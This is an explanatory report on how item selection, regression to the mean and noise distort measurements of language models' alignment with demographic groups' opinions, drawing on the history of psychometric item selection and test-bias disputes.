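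A slope estimated from divisive items applies to the whole pool only if the relationship between shift and gap is a straight line, and dropping the items with small gaps removes the evidence needed to check this. For example, a model might reflect the famous disputes between two parties but not their milder differences, moving half the gap on items with a gap above 0.2 and not at all on the others. A researcher who keeps only the divisive items will find a slope of about 0.5 and might assume that it applies to the whole pool, even though the model hasn't moved on most items. Estimating the slope over the whole pool would reveal the mistake.

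Preacher and colleagues accept extreme-groups designs when each measurement is expensive. But they point out that researchers who discard the middle cases after collecting all the data lose information without saving anything.

### Groups with evenly spread answers

An alignment score depends on how a group's answers are spread as well as on what the group thinks. In a census study that didn't involve opinions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seemed to represent best the groups with the most evenly spread answers. They found the same trend when they repeated the analysis on about 3,800 questions from the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and the cross-national surveys that Durmus and colleagues had used.

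The explanation is simple for a model that answers at random. One common measure of the difference between two sets of answers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has a convenient property when one of the sets is perfectly even. With *N* options, the divergence of a group's answers from random ones is

log *N* − *H*

where *H* is the entropy of the group's answers. Nothing about the content of the answers appears in the formula, so a random answerer will rank groups by entropy alone.

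This casts doubt on well-known results from Santurkar and colleagues, who reported that models without any tuning on human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, and that people over 65 and the widowed were poorly represented. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the first groups are exactly those whose answers are nearest to random within their categories, and the second are those whose answers are furthest from it. Before they corrected for the order of the options, the trend had three exceptions, all Llama chat models whose initial training had used the most computing power.

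Selecting items changes how evenly each group's answers are spread, and can therefore change which group a model seems to favour. Here are three invented yes/no items and a model that flips a coin:

| Item | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Gap | Coin's score with A | Coin's score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 85% | 65% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 55% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
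| Average | | | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Over all three items, the coin appears slightly closer to group B. On the most divisive item alone, it appears much closer to group A, because A is split on it while B is nearly unanimous. Selecting items by the gap between two parties can therefore make a model with no views look like a supporter of one party, if that party is split on the issues that divide them and the other is united.

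Random answering is a reasonable stand-in for the models of 2023, but not for most recent ones. Even GPT-3.5-Turbo fits it badly. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports that this model failed to match more demographic groups as people's answers to a question became more varied. It failed to match nearly all of them on the most varied questions, where a random answerer should do best. The paper suggests that the model may respond poorly to descriptions of a group, or that its developers may have trained it to be careful on controversial topics. Another possible explanation is that the model put most of its probability on one or two answers.

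Wightman and colleagues' results fit that last explanation better than random answering, given how often their models gave the same answer again. However, their method differed from that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who averaged each model's answer probabilities over different orders of the options. Wightman and colleagues kept the order fixed and let the models reply freely. They also checked for a related artefact. An answer in the middle of the scale is never more than half the scale away from anyone's, so a model that always picks the midpoint will look well aligned with any group that avoids the extremes. Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores that such a model would get and concluded that people's tendency to give extreme answers does not explain their main findings, though they thought it could still contribute, especially for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which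 tend to answer at the midpoint. Those two models also have the highest average alignment scores of the ten, 0.745 and 0.708 on the questions that all ten answered.

Whether selection raises or lowers a model's score thus depends on how the model tends to answer. Suppose 95% of both groups say yes to one item, while 65% of one group and 35% of the other say yes to a second. A model that answers at random scores 0.55 with both groups on the first item and 0.85 with both on the second. A model that always says yes scores 0.95 on the first and, averaged over the two groups, 0.50 on the second. If a steering prompt only makes the always-yes model answer at random, its average score falls by 0.40 on the first item and rises by 0.35 on the second. A researcher who had dropped the first item as uninformative would report this change as an improvement in alignment with both groups.

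## When does regression to the mean create or hide a shift?

The last section treated every group gap as exactly known. In practice, sampling error inflates some observed gaps, so most of the items with the largest gaps will show smaller ones in a second survey. Whether this distorts an alignment shift depends on which measurements the researcher repeats.

### From heights to school programmes

The word "regression" comes from Francis Galton's 1886 study of heights, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. Galton compared 928 adults with their parents, 205 couples, after multiplying the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's. When a couple's average height differed from the population average of 68¼ inches, their children's heights typically differed from it in the same direction, but only two-thirds as much. For example, parents three inches above average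 typically had children two inches above average. Galton thought this happened because children inherit partly from more distant ancestors, whose heights are average on the whole.

His own table shows that this can't be the full explanation. Reading it in the other direction, Galton found that a man three inches above average typically had parents only one inch above it, and sons don't pass their height on to their parents. Regression appears in both directions because the two measurements are imperfectly correlated, so an extreme value of one usually goes with a less extreme value of the other. (The fraction is one-third in this direction because the average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height.)

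Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, warned educational researchers about the same effect. In their invented data, pupils take two tests with an average score of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, and learn nothing in between. Those who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second. A school that had given these pupils extra lessons would think the lessons had worked. Campbell and Stanley recommended running the analysis backwards as a check. Pupils who scored 7 on the second test average 8.5 on the first, so in the same data these pupils seem to get worse.

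Campbell and Stanley add that a group chosen for some unrelated reason need not regress, even if its average is extreme, because luck has raised some members' scores and lowered others'. Regression needs a selection rule that favours scores that luck has moved in one direction. It can also happen when the group was selected on neither of the two scores being compared. Suppose a teacher picks the pupils who failed a class exam, gives them a standard test straight away and gives them another version three months later. The exam will probably correlate more closely with the earlier test, so the pupils will be nearer the average on the later one. Campbell and Stanley call this rise a "pseudogain". Opinion items chosen from one year's poll could behave the same way if a researcher scored a model against another poll from that year and then against a later one.

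Regression was also at issue in a dispute over Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children. The Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University compared children who had attended between 1965 and 1968 with a matched sample who had not. *Assessing the Evaluations of Early Childhood Education Programs* recounts that they judged the summer programme ineffective at producing lasting gains and the full-year one "marginally effective" for some cognitive skills. Campbell and Erlebacher argued in 1970 that comparisons of this kind make such programmes look harmful. If the untreated children come from a population with higher ability, a Head Start child with the same first score as an untreated child was probably luckier, and the Head Start child's later score regresses toward a lower average than the untreated child's.

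Barnow (1972), in *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect*, rebuilt their model with 2,000 simulated children from two populations, averaging 4 and 6 points, and a programme that had no effect. The usual statistical adjustment made the programme appear to lower children's scores by one point. But Barnow mainly argued that this bias is avoidable. When he assigned the children to the programme by their first test score alone and adjusted for that score, the estimated effect was only 0.02 points.

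Barnow's correction works only if the analyst knows the selection rule, and nobody can reconstruct that rule for OpinionQA's 500 contentious questions. The Head Start problem could also arise if someone matched political questions with questions about books by their observed gaps, to test whether models do worse on taste than on politics. If groups generally differ less about books, chance will account for more of the observed gap in the book questions than in the political questions matched with them.

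### How far a gap falls back

Take yes/no items, and let the signed gap be group A's percentage of "yes" answers minus group B's. The observed gap *D* is the true gap plus sampling error. Suppose the true gaps in the pool have mean μ and standard deviation τ, the sampling error has standard deviation σ, and both are roughly normal. The expected true gap for an item with observed gap *D* is then

μ + ρ(*D* − μ), where ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

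Here ρ is the *reliability* of the observed gaps, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items. If ρ is 1, the gaps don't regress. If ρ is 0, every observed difference between items is due to chance, and the best estimate of each item's real gap is the pool's average. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only cases selected by a first measurement.

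Suppose the signed gaps average zero, and the standard deviation is 6 points for the true gaps and 4 points for the sampling error. Reliability is then 36/52, or 0.69, so an item with an observed gap of 15 points has an expected true gap of about 10.4 points. Only about one in twelve such items has a true gap of 15 points or more.

The missing 4.6 points are an example of the *winner's curse*, the overestimation of a quantity selected because its estimate was large. The idea comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the lot's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the rankings of AI models on public tests, and estimates that luck added 0.9 points to the leading score of 79.2% on one set of 500 programming tasks. The error is small because a score averaged over 500 tasks is fairly precise. A group gap on a single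 question isn't averaged over many questions, so its precision depends entirely on how many people answered.

The polls behind OpinionQA had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. In the smallest poll, two groups that each made up a third of the sample would have about 840 members each. The sampling error of their gap on an evenly split item would be 2.4 points, and the reliability would be 0.86 if true gaps were spread as above. Two groups that each made up 1% of the sample would have only about 25 members each. Their gap would have a sampling error of 14 points and a reliability of 0.15, so an observed gap of 15 points would suggest a true gap of about 2.3 points. Santurkar and colleagues used 22 groups, some large, such as Democrats, and some small, such as Hindus. If they counted all pairs of groups equally when looking for frequent disagreement, noise in the smallest groups may have put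 some questions on the list.

The formula also requires a choice of pool. *Scientific Misunderstanding* illustrates this with a puzzle in which the same male student should expect to gain or lose weight depending on whether he is compared with all students or only with men. The same problem arises with opinion items. Suppose questions about religion have an average signed gap of 8 points, with the same spread around that average as before. An observed gap of 15 on one of them then suggests a true gap of 12.8, rather than the 10.4 from the wider pool. Both estimates are correct for their pools, but the one from the narrower pool uses more of what the researcher knows.

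### When the survey's noise is drawn again

In most cases, if noise helped to select the items and the researcher then measures them again with fresh noise, the new measurements will regress toward the mean. If the same noise enters both measurements, it will largely cancel from the difference between them, but it will still bias each measurement and any ratio of the two.

Suppose a researcher keeps items with observed gaps of about 15 points and asks a model to answer them as each group would. If the model does this perfectly, its two sets of answers will differ by about 10.4 points, the true gap between the populations. Compared with the survey, the model will seem to shrink the difference between the groups by almost a third, a fault researchers call *flattening*. The opposite fault, *caricature*, would go unnoticed here, because a model that exaggerated every true gap by 44% would match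 the survey almost exactly.

Part of this bias exists even without selection. Sampling error makes gaps look larger on average, most obviously where two groups agree, because any error then produces a gap. Over the whole pool in this example, the average size of the gap is 4.8 points in the populations and 5.8 in the survey, so a perfect model would show 83% of the observed disagreement. Keeping only items with gaps near 15 points lowers that to 69%. A model that had memorised the survey's published results might avoid the bias by reproducing the sampling errors too.

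Repeating the human survey has a similar effect. The gaps on the selected items fall from 15 points to about 10.4, and a researcher could easily conclude that the groups are converging. Campbell and Stanley's backward check would reveal the mistake. The items with the largest gaps in the new survey would mostly have had smaller gaps in the old one, as if the groups were moving apart. Checking the whole pool would also reveal it, because the average gap there would be about the same in both surveys.

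A new survey can also make an unchanged model seem to shift. Suppose a model answers exactly as the whole of group B would, and we score it against group A. If the survey reached equal numbers of people from each group, about half of the 4.6 points of luck will be in each group's figure. The model will look 12.7 points from group A in the original survey and 10.4 points in the new one. Its alignment score rises by 0.023, although neither the model nor the group has changed. That is almost as large as the shift of 0.024 over a whole pool in the last section, which came from an instruction that really moved a model 30% of the way from one group to the other.

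### When the model's noise is drawn again

Developers select items by the model's own errors when they find the questions on which its answers are furthest from some group's, try to fix the model, and retest it on the same questions.

Suppose a model's distances from a group average 0.20 over the pool, with a true standard deviation of 0.05 and measurement noise of 0.03. Reliability is 0.0025/0.0034, or about 0.74. If someone runs the same model again, items first measured at 0.30 will average 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.10, or about 0.27. The developer will see an alignment shift of almost 0.03 even though the model hasn't changed. Items first measured at 0.10 will rise to about 0.13 on average, so a developer who checks whether a fix harmed the model's best questions will see apparent harm even if the fix caused none. The same thing happens when someone picks the worst-represented groups instead of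 the worst items.

A noise estimate of 0.03 is optimistic for a researcher who samples answers. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what happens when users switch between commercial models, notes that the same model gives varying answers to the same query. If a model answers yes half the time, estimating that share with an error of 0.03 takes about 280 repetitions per question. With 20 repetitions the error is 0.11, and items measured at 0.30 would fall to about 0.22.

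Some researchers avoid this noise by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model, as Santurkar and colleagues did. An exact rerun then gives the same result, so nothing regresses. But a test of steering changes the prompt. If the model did badly on some items because of a quirk in how it handled the original prompt, new wording may remove the quirk whether or not it names a group. Campbell and Stanley note that regression depends on the correlation between two measurements, and that both error and systematic differences can lower that correlation.

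In *Beyond the Mean*, for example, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions to Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, ten times each. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 38.6%. He set aside the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Of the 454 remaining questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most a fifth of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Of the 187 that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least four-fifths of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Someone could therefore have reported either large progress or a large decline by choosing questions according to Llama 3's score.

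Randomness in the answers explains little of this, since Cacioli estimated the reliability of the ten-run scores at about 0.97 for both versions. Different questions were hard for the two versions, and a model's score can't fall much on a question it nearly always gets wrong. Cacioli describes the pattern as regression toward the middle, but also found effects that regression can't explain, such as a loss in physics alongside gains in economics, law and psychology.

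Researchers can correct for noise in the answers by measuring the baseline again after choosing the items and comparing the changed model with the new measurement. To correct for quirks of wording, they need a control that also changes the prompt. They could add a neutral instruction of similar length, such as one to answer as a survey respondent. This serves as the control group that Campbell and Stanley recommended for schools. Both sets of answers regress, so subtracting the control's shift leaves the effect of naming the group.

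### When the same survey scores both measurements

Most steering tests select items by the human gap and then use the same human answers to score the model before and after steering. If the model hasn't changed, the expected shift is zero. The sampling error that helped an item get into the test affects the model's distance from the group equally before and after, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one distance from the other. Randomness in the model's answers doesn't change this, because it played no part in choosing the items. Selection by human gap can therefore magnify a shift in this design but can't create one.

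The individual scores are still wrong. On an item with an observed gap of 15 points, the model that answers like group B appears to be 12.7 points from group A, but the true distance is 10.4. If an instruction moves it 30% of the way to group A, or 3.1 points, its measured distance falls to 9.6. The measured shift of 3.1 points is correct because both measured distances are too large by the same 2.3 points.

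Dividing the shift by the gap brings the error back. The last section recommended such a ratio, or the slope of movement against gap, because selection does not inflate it. But dividing the shift of 3.1 by the observed gap of 15 gives 0.21 instead of 0.30, which makes the model look less responsive than it is. Dividing 0.21 by the reliability, 0.69, gives the correct 0.30. Selecting items by their observed gaps doesn't change the slope, so a researcher who kept the whole pool would also find 0.21 and need the same correction. Barnow relied on this property of the slope, which he took from a textbook by Lord and Novick, when he showed that selection by pretest score need not bias an evaluation.

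Cancellation fails when the model reaches or passes the group. If steering turned the group B model into a perfect copy of group A, it would still appear 2.8 points from the survey on average, because the survey result itself contains error. Its measured shift would be 9.9 points, although it had moved 10.4. This error is much larger for small groups. On an evenly split yes/no item, a model that perfectly matched a group with 25 respondents would score about 0.92 with it, compared with 0.99 for a group with 840. A low score with a small group may therefore partly reflect how few of its members answered the survey.

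The direction of the bias in each case is as follows:

| Items chosen for | What the researcher measures again | Likely false result |
|---|---|---|
| Large human gap | The human survey | The groups seem to converge |
| Large human gap | Nothing, but compares the model's imitation of both groups with the old survey | The model seems to flatten differences |
| Large human gap | The target group's answers, for an unchanged model near the other group | The model seems to move toward the target group |
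| Large human gap | The model only, using the old survey twice | No false shift, but distances look too large and the share of the gap closed looks too small |
| Poor model score | The model | The model seems to improve |
| Good model score | The model | The model seems to get worse |

### Random changes and the best of three prompts

When a researcher uses the same survey twice, an unchanged model shows no shift on average, but a model that has changed at random can show one. Suppose a new prompt contains nothing about any group but randomly moves the model's percentage of "yes" answers on each item up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Movements toward and away from the group balance out if the model began 30 points from it, but any movement increases the distance if the model began exactly where the group was. This *floor effect* arises because a distance can't be less than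 zero.

Here is the average distance after one such random change, and the average if the researcher tries three independent random changes on each item and keeps the one closest to the group:

| Distance before | After one random change | Best of three random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 21.5 |

The middle column shows how a divisive subset can hide damage. In an extreme case, a model starts 30 points from a group on ten divisive items and matches it on the other ninety. A steering prompt moves the model 30% of the way to the group on the ten items and causes random changes of 10 points on all hundred. Alignment improves by 0.089 on the ten divisive items but worsens by 0.063 over the whole pool, because each of the other items loses 0.08. Both figures are accurate, but reporting only the first would hide that the prompt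 made the model a worse match for the group overall.

The last column is relevant to OpinionQA's steering test, in which the steered model got the best of three prompts on each question and the unsteered model got only one. In the example above, the best of three prompts that change the answers at random would produce a gain of 8.5 points on items where the model began 30 points from the group, and a loss of 3.3 points on items where it already matched the group. Selecting items by human gap creates no shift by itself when the same survey scores both measurements, but it can when combined with the best-of-three rule. The false gain tends to be largest on items where the model starts far from the group.

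The real effect in OpinionQA was probably smaller. All three prompts named the same group, so they presumably had similar effects on each question, and choosing among them helps only to the extent that their effects differ. If the changes had a correlation of 0.5, the gain from random movement on the items at 30 points would be about 6 points instead of 8.5. The ada model failed to improve, which also suggests that three tries aren't always worth a lot. But its failure is weak evidence about how the rule affected the other eight models, because ada started closer than any of them to every ideological group over the full set of questions and so had less to gain from random changes and more to lose.

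Choosing one prompt for the whole test would have removed most of the problem. Random changes that are independent between questions largely average out over 500 questions, so picking the best of three prompts overall would give an advantage of about 0.4 of a point. Using one prompt would also have been closer to how anyone could use steering in practice, since choosing a different prompt for each question requires knowing the group's answers in advance.

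Research on other AI tests suggests that selection inflates scores more when each choice rests on less data. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small set of questions. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. OpinionQA's rule chose each prompt by its result on a single question, though from only three candidates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned prompts with default ones on eleven models and found that using separate questions for choosing and scoring could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The same separation, known as cross-fitting, would work for steering prompts if the researcher chose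 one prompt for each group using half of the questions and scored it on the rest.

Santurkar and colleagues used the best of three prompts for each question because they wanted to know whether a model *can* be steered toward a group. This generous rule makes their main negative result more convincing, because the disparities between groups remained despite it. Their finding that eight of the nine models moved somewhat closer to the groups is less secure. To learn how much of that gain came from naming the group, someone would have to give the unsteered model three neutral prompts and keep its best answer to each question too.

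## What did psychological testing learn from choosing items by group difference?

Psychologists began choosing test items by how differently two groups answered them almost a century before anyone tried it on language models. They ran into several of the problems described so far and found remedies for some, including the cross-fitting discussed at the end of the last section.

### Keeping whatever separates two groups

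In 1927 Edward Strong, a psychologist at Stanford, published a test of vocational interests. It asked people whether they liked, disliked or were indifferent to a long list of occupations, school subjects and pastimes. Strong compared the answers of men in a given occupation with those of men in general, and the answers that set the occupation apart counted toward its score. If engineers had been more likely than other men to say they liked gardening, that answer would have raised a person's engineer score, even if nobody could explain the connection.

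In the 1940s, Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley applied this method to psychiatric diagnosis in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). They built its main scales from true–false statements that patients with a given diagnosis answered differently from people who were not patients. Choosing items because known groups answer them differently, regardless of the items' content, is called *criterion keying*.

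The method makes sense because people misjudge themselves or slant their answers, and a psychologist's theory of what engineers enjoy may be wrong. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual on selecting workers, held that tests and questionnaires "mean nothing in themselves" until the investigator has compared them with success at work. Someone who only wants to predict which job will suit a person doesn't need to know why an item works.

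Exam writers make a similar comparison, but they form the two groups from the test's own scores. The *discrimination index* of a question is the share of top scorers who answer it correctly minus the share of bottom scorers who do. By convention each group holds 27% of the candidates, so an exam with 370 candidates gives groups of 100. If 80 of the top 100 and 35 of the bottom 100 get a question right, its index is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. This method saved a lot of work before computers. *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table* (Fan, 1952) described a table that converted the two percentages into measures of difficulty and discrimination.

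Truman Kelley justified the odd figure of 27% in 1939. More extreme groups differ more, but they contain fewer people, so chance affects the comparison more. If ability follows a normal curve, the difference between the groups' averages, divided by its standard error, is proportional to

φ(*z*) / √*q*

where *q* is the share of candidates in each group, *z* is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ is the height of the normal curve there. This is largest when *q* is 0.27. The peak is flat, though. Comparing the top and bottom halves gives 89% of the maximum, and comparing the top and bottom tenths gives 87%.

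Selecting questions that correlate with the total score can gradually change what a test measures. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, imagine a test of 100 questions. Eighty measure only the intended ability, on which groups A and B are equal, and the other 20 also favour group A. Those 20 will tend to correlate best with the total, because the total includes the advantage they give to A. An exam writer who ignores group membership will therefore prefer them for the next version, and the test will become more biased each time. An opinion test could drift in the same way if a researcher kept the items that correlated best with the rest, since this would retain items that followed the main party divide and drop those that cut across it.

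### Cureton's chance test

Edward Cureton showed how badly item selection can mislead in a short 1950 paper, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". He made up a test and assigned each student's "answers" by chance. He then kept the items that happened to correlate with the students' grades and scored the same students on those items alone. The scores had a high *validity coefficient*, which is the correlation between a test's scores and what the test is meant to predict.

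It is easy to see why by working through an invented case. Take 30 students and 100 items, each "answered" by a coin toss. The true correlation of every item with grades is zero, but with so few students the observed correlations will have a standard deviation of about 0.19. The best 20 items will average about 0.26. Each is a poor predictor, but their errors are largely independent and partly cancel when someone adds them up. The 20-item score will correlate with grades at

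20 × 0.26 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.26²) ≈ 0.77

which any test publisher would be delighted to report. (The second term under the root is there because items that all correlate with grades in this sample also correlate slightly with each other.) For 30 new students, the expected correlation is zero. With 300 students in the original sample, the same procedure would still give a worthless test a validity of about 0.34.

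Psychologists had suspected the problem for some time. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) traces this suspicion to Selmer Larson, who wrote in 1931 that a correlation based on several predictors is likely to be deceptively large in the data that produced it. Larson worked out a formula to correct for this, and others followed, but these formulas need assumptions that often fail. Testing the predictors on new people avoids those assumptions. At a symposium in 1950, Charles Mosier argued that psychologists *must* do this. He also proposed developing the test on each half of the sample and checking it on the other, to avoid wasting half the data. At the same symposium, Cureton explained that the usual method "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends".

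This became standard practice in statistics, and later in machine learning, as cross-validation. Researchers still forget it when the selection doesn't look like model fitting. Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, quotes the psychologist Hal Pashler, who noticed that Cureton had described the flaw behind some suspiciously high correlations in brain imaging. Researchers had picked the small brain regions whose activity correlated best with a personality measure, then reported the correlation in the same data. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* argues that the problem extends well beyond neuroscience, because researchers also select stimuli, task settings and variables in ways that inflate effects.

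Cureton's lesson applies directly to opinion items. A researcher who picks items because two groups differ on them, then reports how well those items separate the groups in the same survey, has repeated Cureton's procedure with better data. Mosier's solution also works here. The researcher would choose the items using half the respondents, measure the gap between the groups in the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

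### What a masculinity score measured

Cross-validation can show that a set of items really separates two groups, but not what the items measure. Working out what they measure caused more trouble, and the best-known example is the test of masculinity and femininity that Lewis Terman and Catharine Cox Miles published in 1936.

Their test covered word associations, inkblots, general knowledge, interests and opinions. The items had in common that males and females tended to answer them differently. The test scored an answer as masculine or feminine depending on which sex gave it more often, and the total placed each person on a single scale from masculine to feminine.

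Anne Constantinople challenged this approach in a 1973 review, which *An undervalued part of the psychology of gender canon* (Hegarty and Coyle, 2005) later reappraised. She questioned whether a sex difference in answers was enough to define masculinity and femininity, and whether the two were opposite ends of one trait. A scale that subtracts feminine answers from masculine ones assumes they are. It gives a person with many interests of both sorts the same middling score as a person with hardly any of either, and collecting more scores cannot distinguish them.

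Nor does the size of the score difference say how different the sexes are. Suppose the averages of men and women differ by 0.3 standard deviations on every item in a scale. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is the correlation between any two of them within each sex, the difference in total scores, again in standard deviations, is

0.3√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here is that difference for scales of various lengths, with the overlap between the two groups' scores:

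| Number of items | Difference if items are unrelated (*r* = 0) | Overlap | Difference if items are related (*r* = 0.1) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.30 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 64% | 0.69 | 73% |
| 50 | 2.12 | 29% | 0.87 | 66% |
| 200 | 4.24 | 3% | 0.93 | 64% |

With 200 unrelated items that each show a small sex difference, hardly any man would score like a woman, even though men and women answer each item mostly alike. A test designer could make the two groups look as different as they liked by adding more such items. The scale separates the groups better when its items are unrelated, because individual quirks then average out, while individual differences in a shared trait would not. A large group difference is therefore no evidence that the items measure a single trait.

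The usual check for that, Cronbach's alpha, can fail too. It usually runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the items in a test correlate more strongly with each other. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the 200 unrelated items would have an alpha of about 0.82, which most psychologists would call good. Among men alone or women alone, alpha would be about zero, because the correlation comes entirely from mixing two groups that differ slightly on every item.

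*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave psychologists terms for distinguishing how well a test predicts group membership from whether it measures a particular trait, which is its *construct validity*. A committee of the American Psychological Association had distinguished four types of validity, each of which needs its own kind of research. A test can predict group membership well even when there is little reason to think it measures the trait.

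An opinion scale built from items that separate Democrats from Republicans has the same weakness. It may predict a person's party well, but the parties would look further apart on a 50-item scale than on a ten-item one. An alignment score avoids this particular inflation because it averages distances over items instead of adding up the answers first. The inflation returns if a researcher adds a model's answers into a single "partisanship" score and reports how many standard deviations steering moved it.

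### The Golden Rule settlement

A dispute over an insurance exam led to a selection rule that worked in the opposite direction. In 1975 Illinois introduced a licensing exam for insurance agents, written by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the SAT. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued in 1976, alleging that it was racially biased and tested things agents didn't need to know. The parties settled in November 1984.

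According to Shapiro and colleagues, the terms required ETS to sort the questions in each subject area into two types. A question was Type I if the correct-answer rate was at least 40% among Black candidates, among White candidates and among all candidates together, and if the Black and White rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Both limits allowed for sampling error. ETS had to use Type I questions first, starting with those that had the smallest racial difference, and could use the other type only when it ran out of Type I questions. A difference counted the same whichever group it favoured.

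ETS also had to publish results by race. In 1985, the first year covered, 83% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. For accident and health insurance, the figures were 74% and 41%.

Both sides' main arguments were in the newspapers within days, as *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported. A lawyer for ETS called inferring bias from a difference in performance "an unwarranted inferential leap". Martin Shapiro, who had advised Golden Rule and later wrote the 1989 article with two of its lawyers, replied that if two questions covered the same material at the same difficulty, there was no good reason to use the one with the larger racial difference.

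Most psychometricians sided with ETS, and did so more firmly as the idea spread. Alabama agreed to a limit of 5 points for its teacher exams, and legislators in several states proposed similar rules. *Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact* (Tesh, 1990) reviews the objections. The most basic was that a group difference can be real. Women are shorter than men on average, but that doesn't make a tape measure biased. If Black candidates had received worse schooling on average, a fair exam would show it, and removing the questions that showed it would not improve anyone's schooling.

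The rule also removed good questions. In *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), Linn and Drasgow applied it to SAT questions and concluded that it failed to detect biased ones and might make tests less reliable and less valid. Only 25 of 85 verbal questions qualified as Type I. Gary Marco's analysis of the SAT found that questions of middling difficulty had the largest racial differences. When nearly everyone gets a question right, or nearly everyone gets it wrong, two groups can't be far apart on it, however much they differ in ability. But questions of middling difficulty are usually the best at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Marco also found that the 40% limit removed many hard questions on which the groups had done about equally badly, and some versions of the rule increased the difference in average scores.

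In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees* (1987), Hackett, Holland and colleagues built short tests that made the racial difference in scores as small or as large as possible while covering the same content at the same average difficulty. They gave these and ordinary tests to random samples of candidates. Minimising the difference lowered alpha from 0.77 to 0.71 for one kind of question and from 0.69 to 0.58 for another, though only 64 Black candidates took those versions. Tesh then tried the rule on four school tests that 1,807 pupils in Georgia had taken. The scores of Black and White pupils moved closer together, but the shortened tests were less reliable and predicted later results less well, and she found no consistent reduction in bias. Her tests used only Type I questions, which is stricter than the settlement required.

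In reply, Shapiro and colleagues denied that the settlement assumed anything about bias. It called for ETS to avoid unnecessary group differences when choosing among questions that served equally well. ETS made these choices within each subject area, so the exam covered the same topics as before. They also reported that the settlement had worked. They found that, at each level of education, Black candidates' pass rates rose between 1985 and 1987 by much more than chance would explain, while White candidates' rates barely changed.

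The effect on the questions looks modest in their own figures. The average question had a racial difference of 10.7 points on six older versions of the life insurance exam, and 10.0, 9.9 and 6.8 points on three newer ones. Their graphs show the last of these. The candidates also differed from year to year, which makes the pass rates harder to compare. The average correlation between a question and the total score fell only from about 0.46 to 0.45, so the damage that critics predicted was hardly visible in Illinois either. ETS had kept many of its usual requirements for selecting questions, which probably limited both the benefit and the harm.

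Sampling error is another likely reason for the modest effect. On one older version, 127 Black and 1,016 White candidates answered the questions, and the racial gaps on individual questions had a standard deviation of 7.0 points. Chance alone would have produced about 4.2, so the reliability of the gaps was only about 0.63. By the regression formula in the last section, a question with no racial gap among these candidates would be expected to have a gap of almost 4 points in the next group of candidates.

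Lloyd Bond's position, which Tesh also describes, seems the most sensible in this dispute. Bond agreed that fixed limits of 40% and 15 points were misguided, but saw nothing wrong with considering group differences when choosing between otherwise equally good questions.

### Comparing people of equal ability

ETS preferred a different method, which it began using in 1987 for insurance exams outside Illinois. This method checks for *differential item functioning*, a difference between groups in how often people of equal ability answer an item correctly. Testers sort candidates by total score and compare the groups within each score level.

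Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take an exam. Seventy of group A and 30 of group B get high scores, and the rest get low ones. Here are the percentages who answer two questions correctly:

| Question | A, high scorers | B, high scorers | A, low scorers | B, low scorers | All of A | All of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 75 | 55 |
| 2 | 75 | 95 | 25 | 45 | 60 | 60 |

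Question 1 has a 20-point gap but no differential item functioning, because people with the same score do equally well on it regardless of group. The gap exists only because more of group A scored high. Question 2 has no gap, but members of group A are 20 points less likely to answer it correctly than members of group B with the same score. The Golden Rule procedure would put question 2 at the top of its list and, ignoring the allowance for sampling error, put question 1 among the questions to use only as a last resort. The presence or absence of a group gap is therefore a poor guide to whether a question is faulty.

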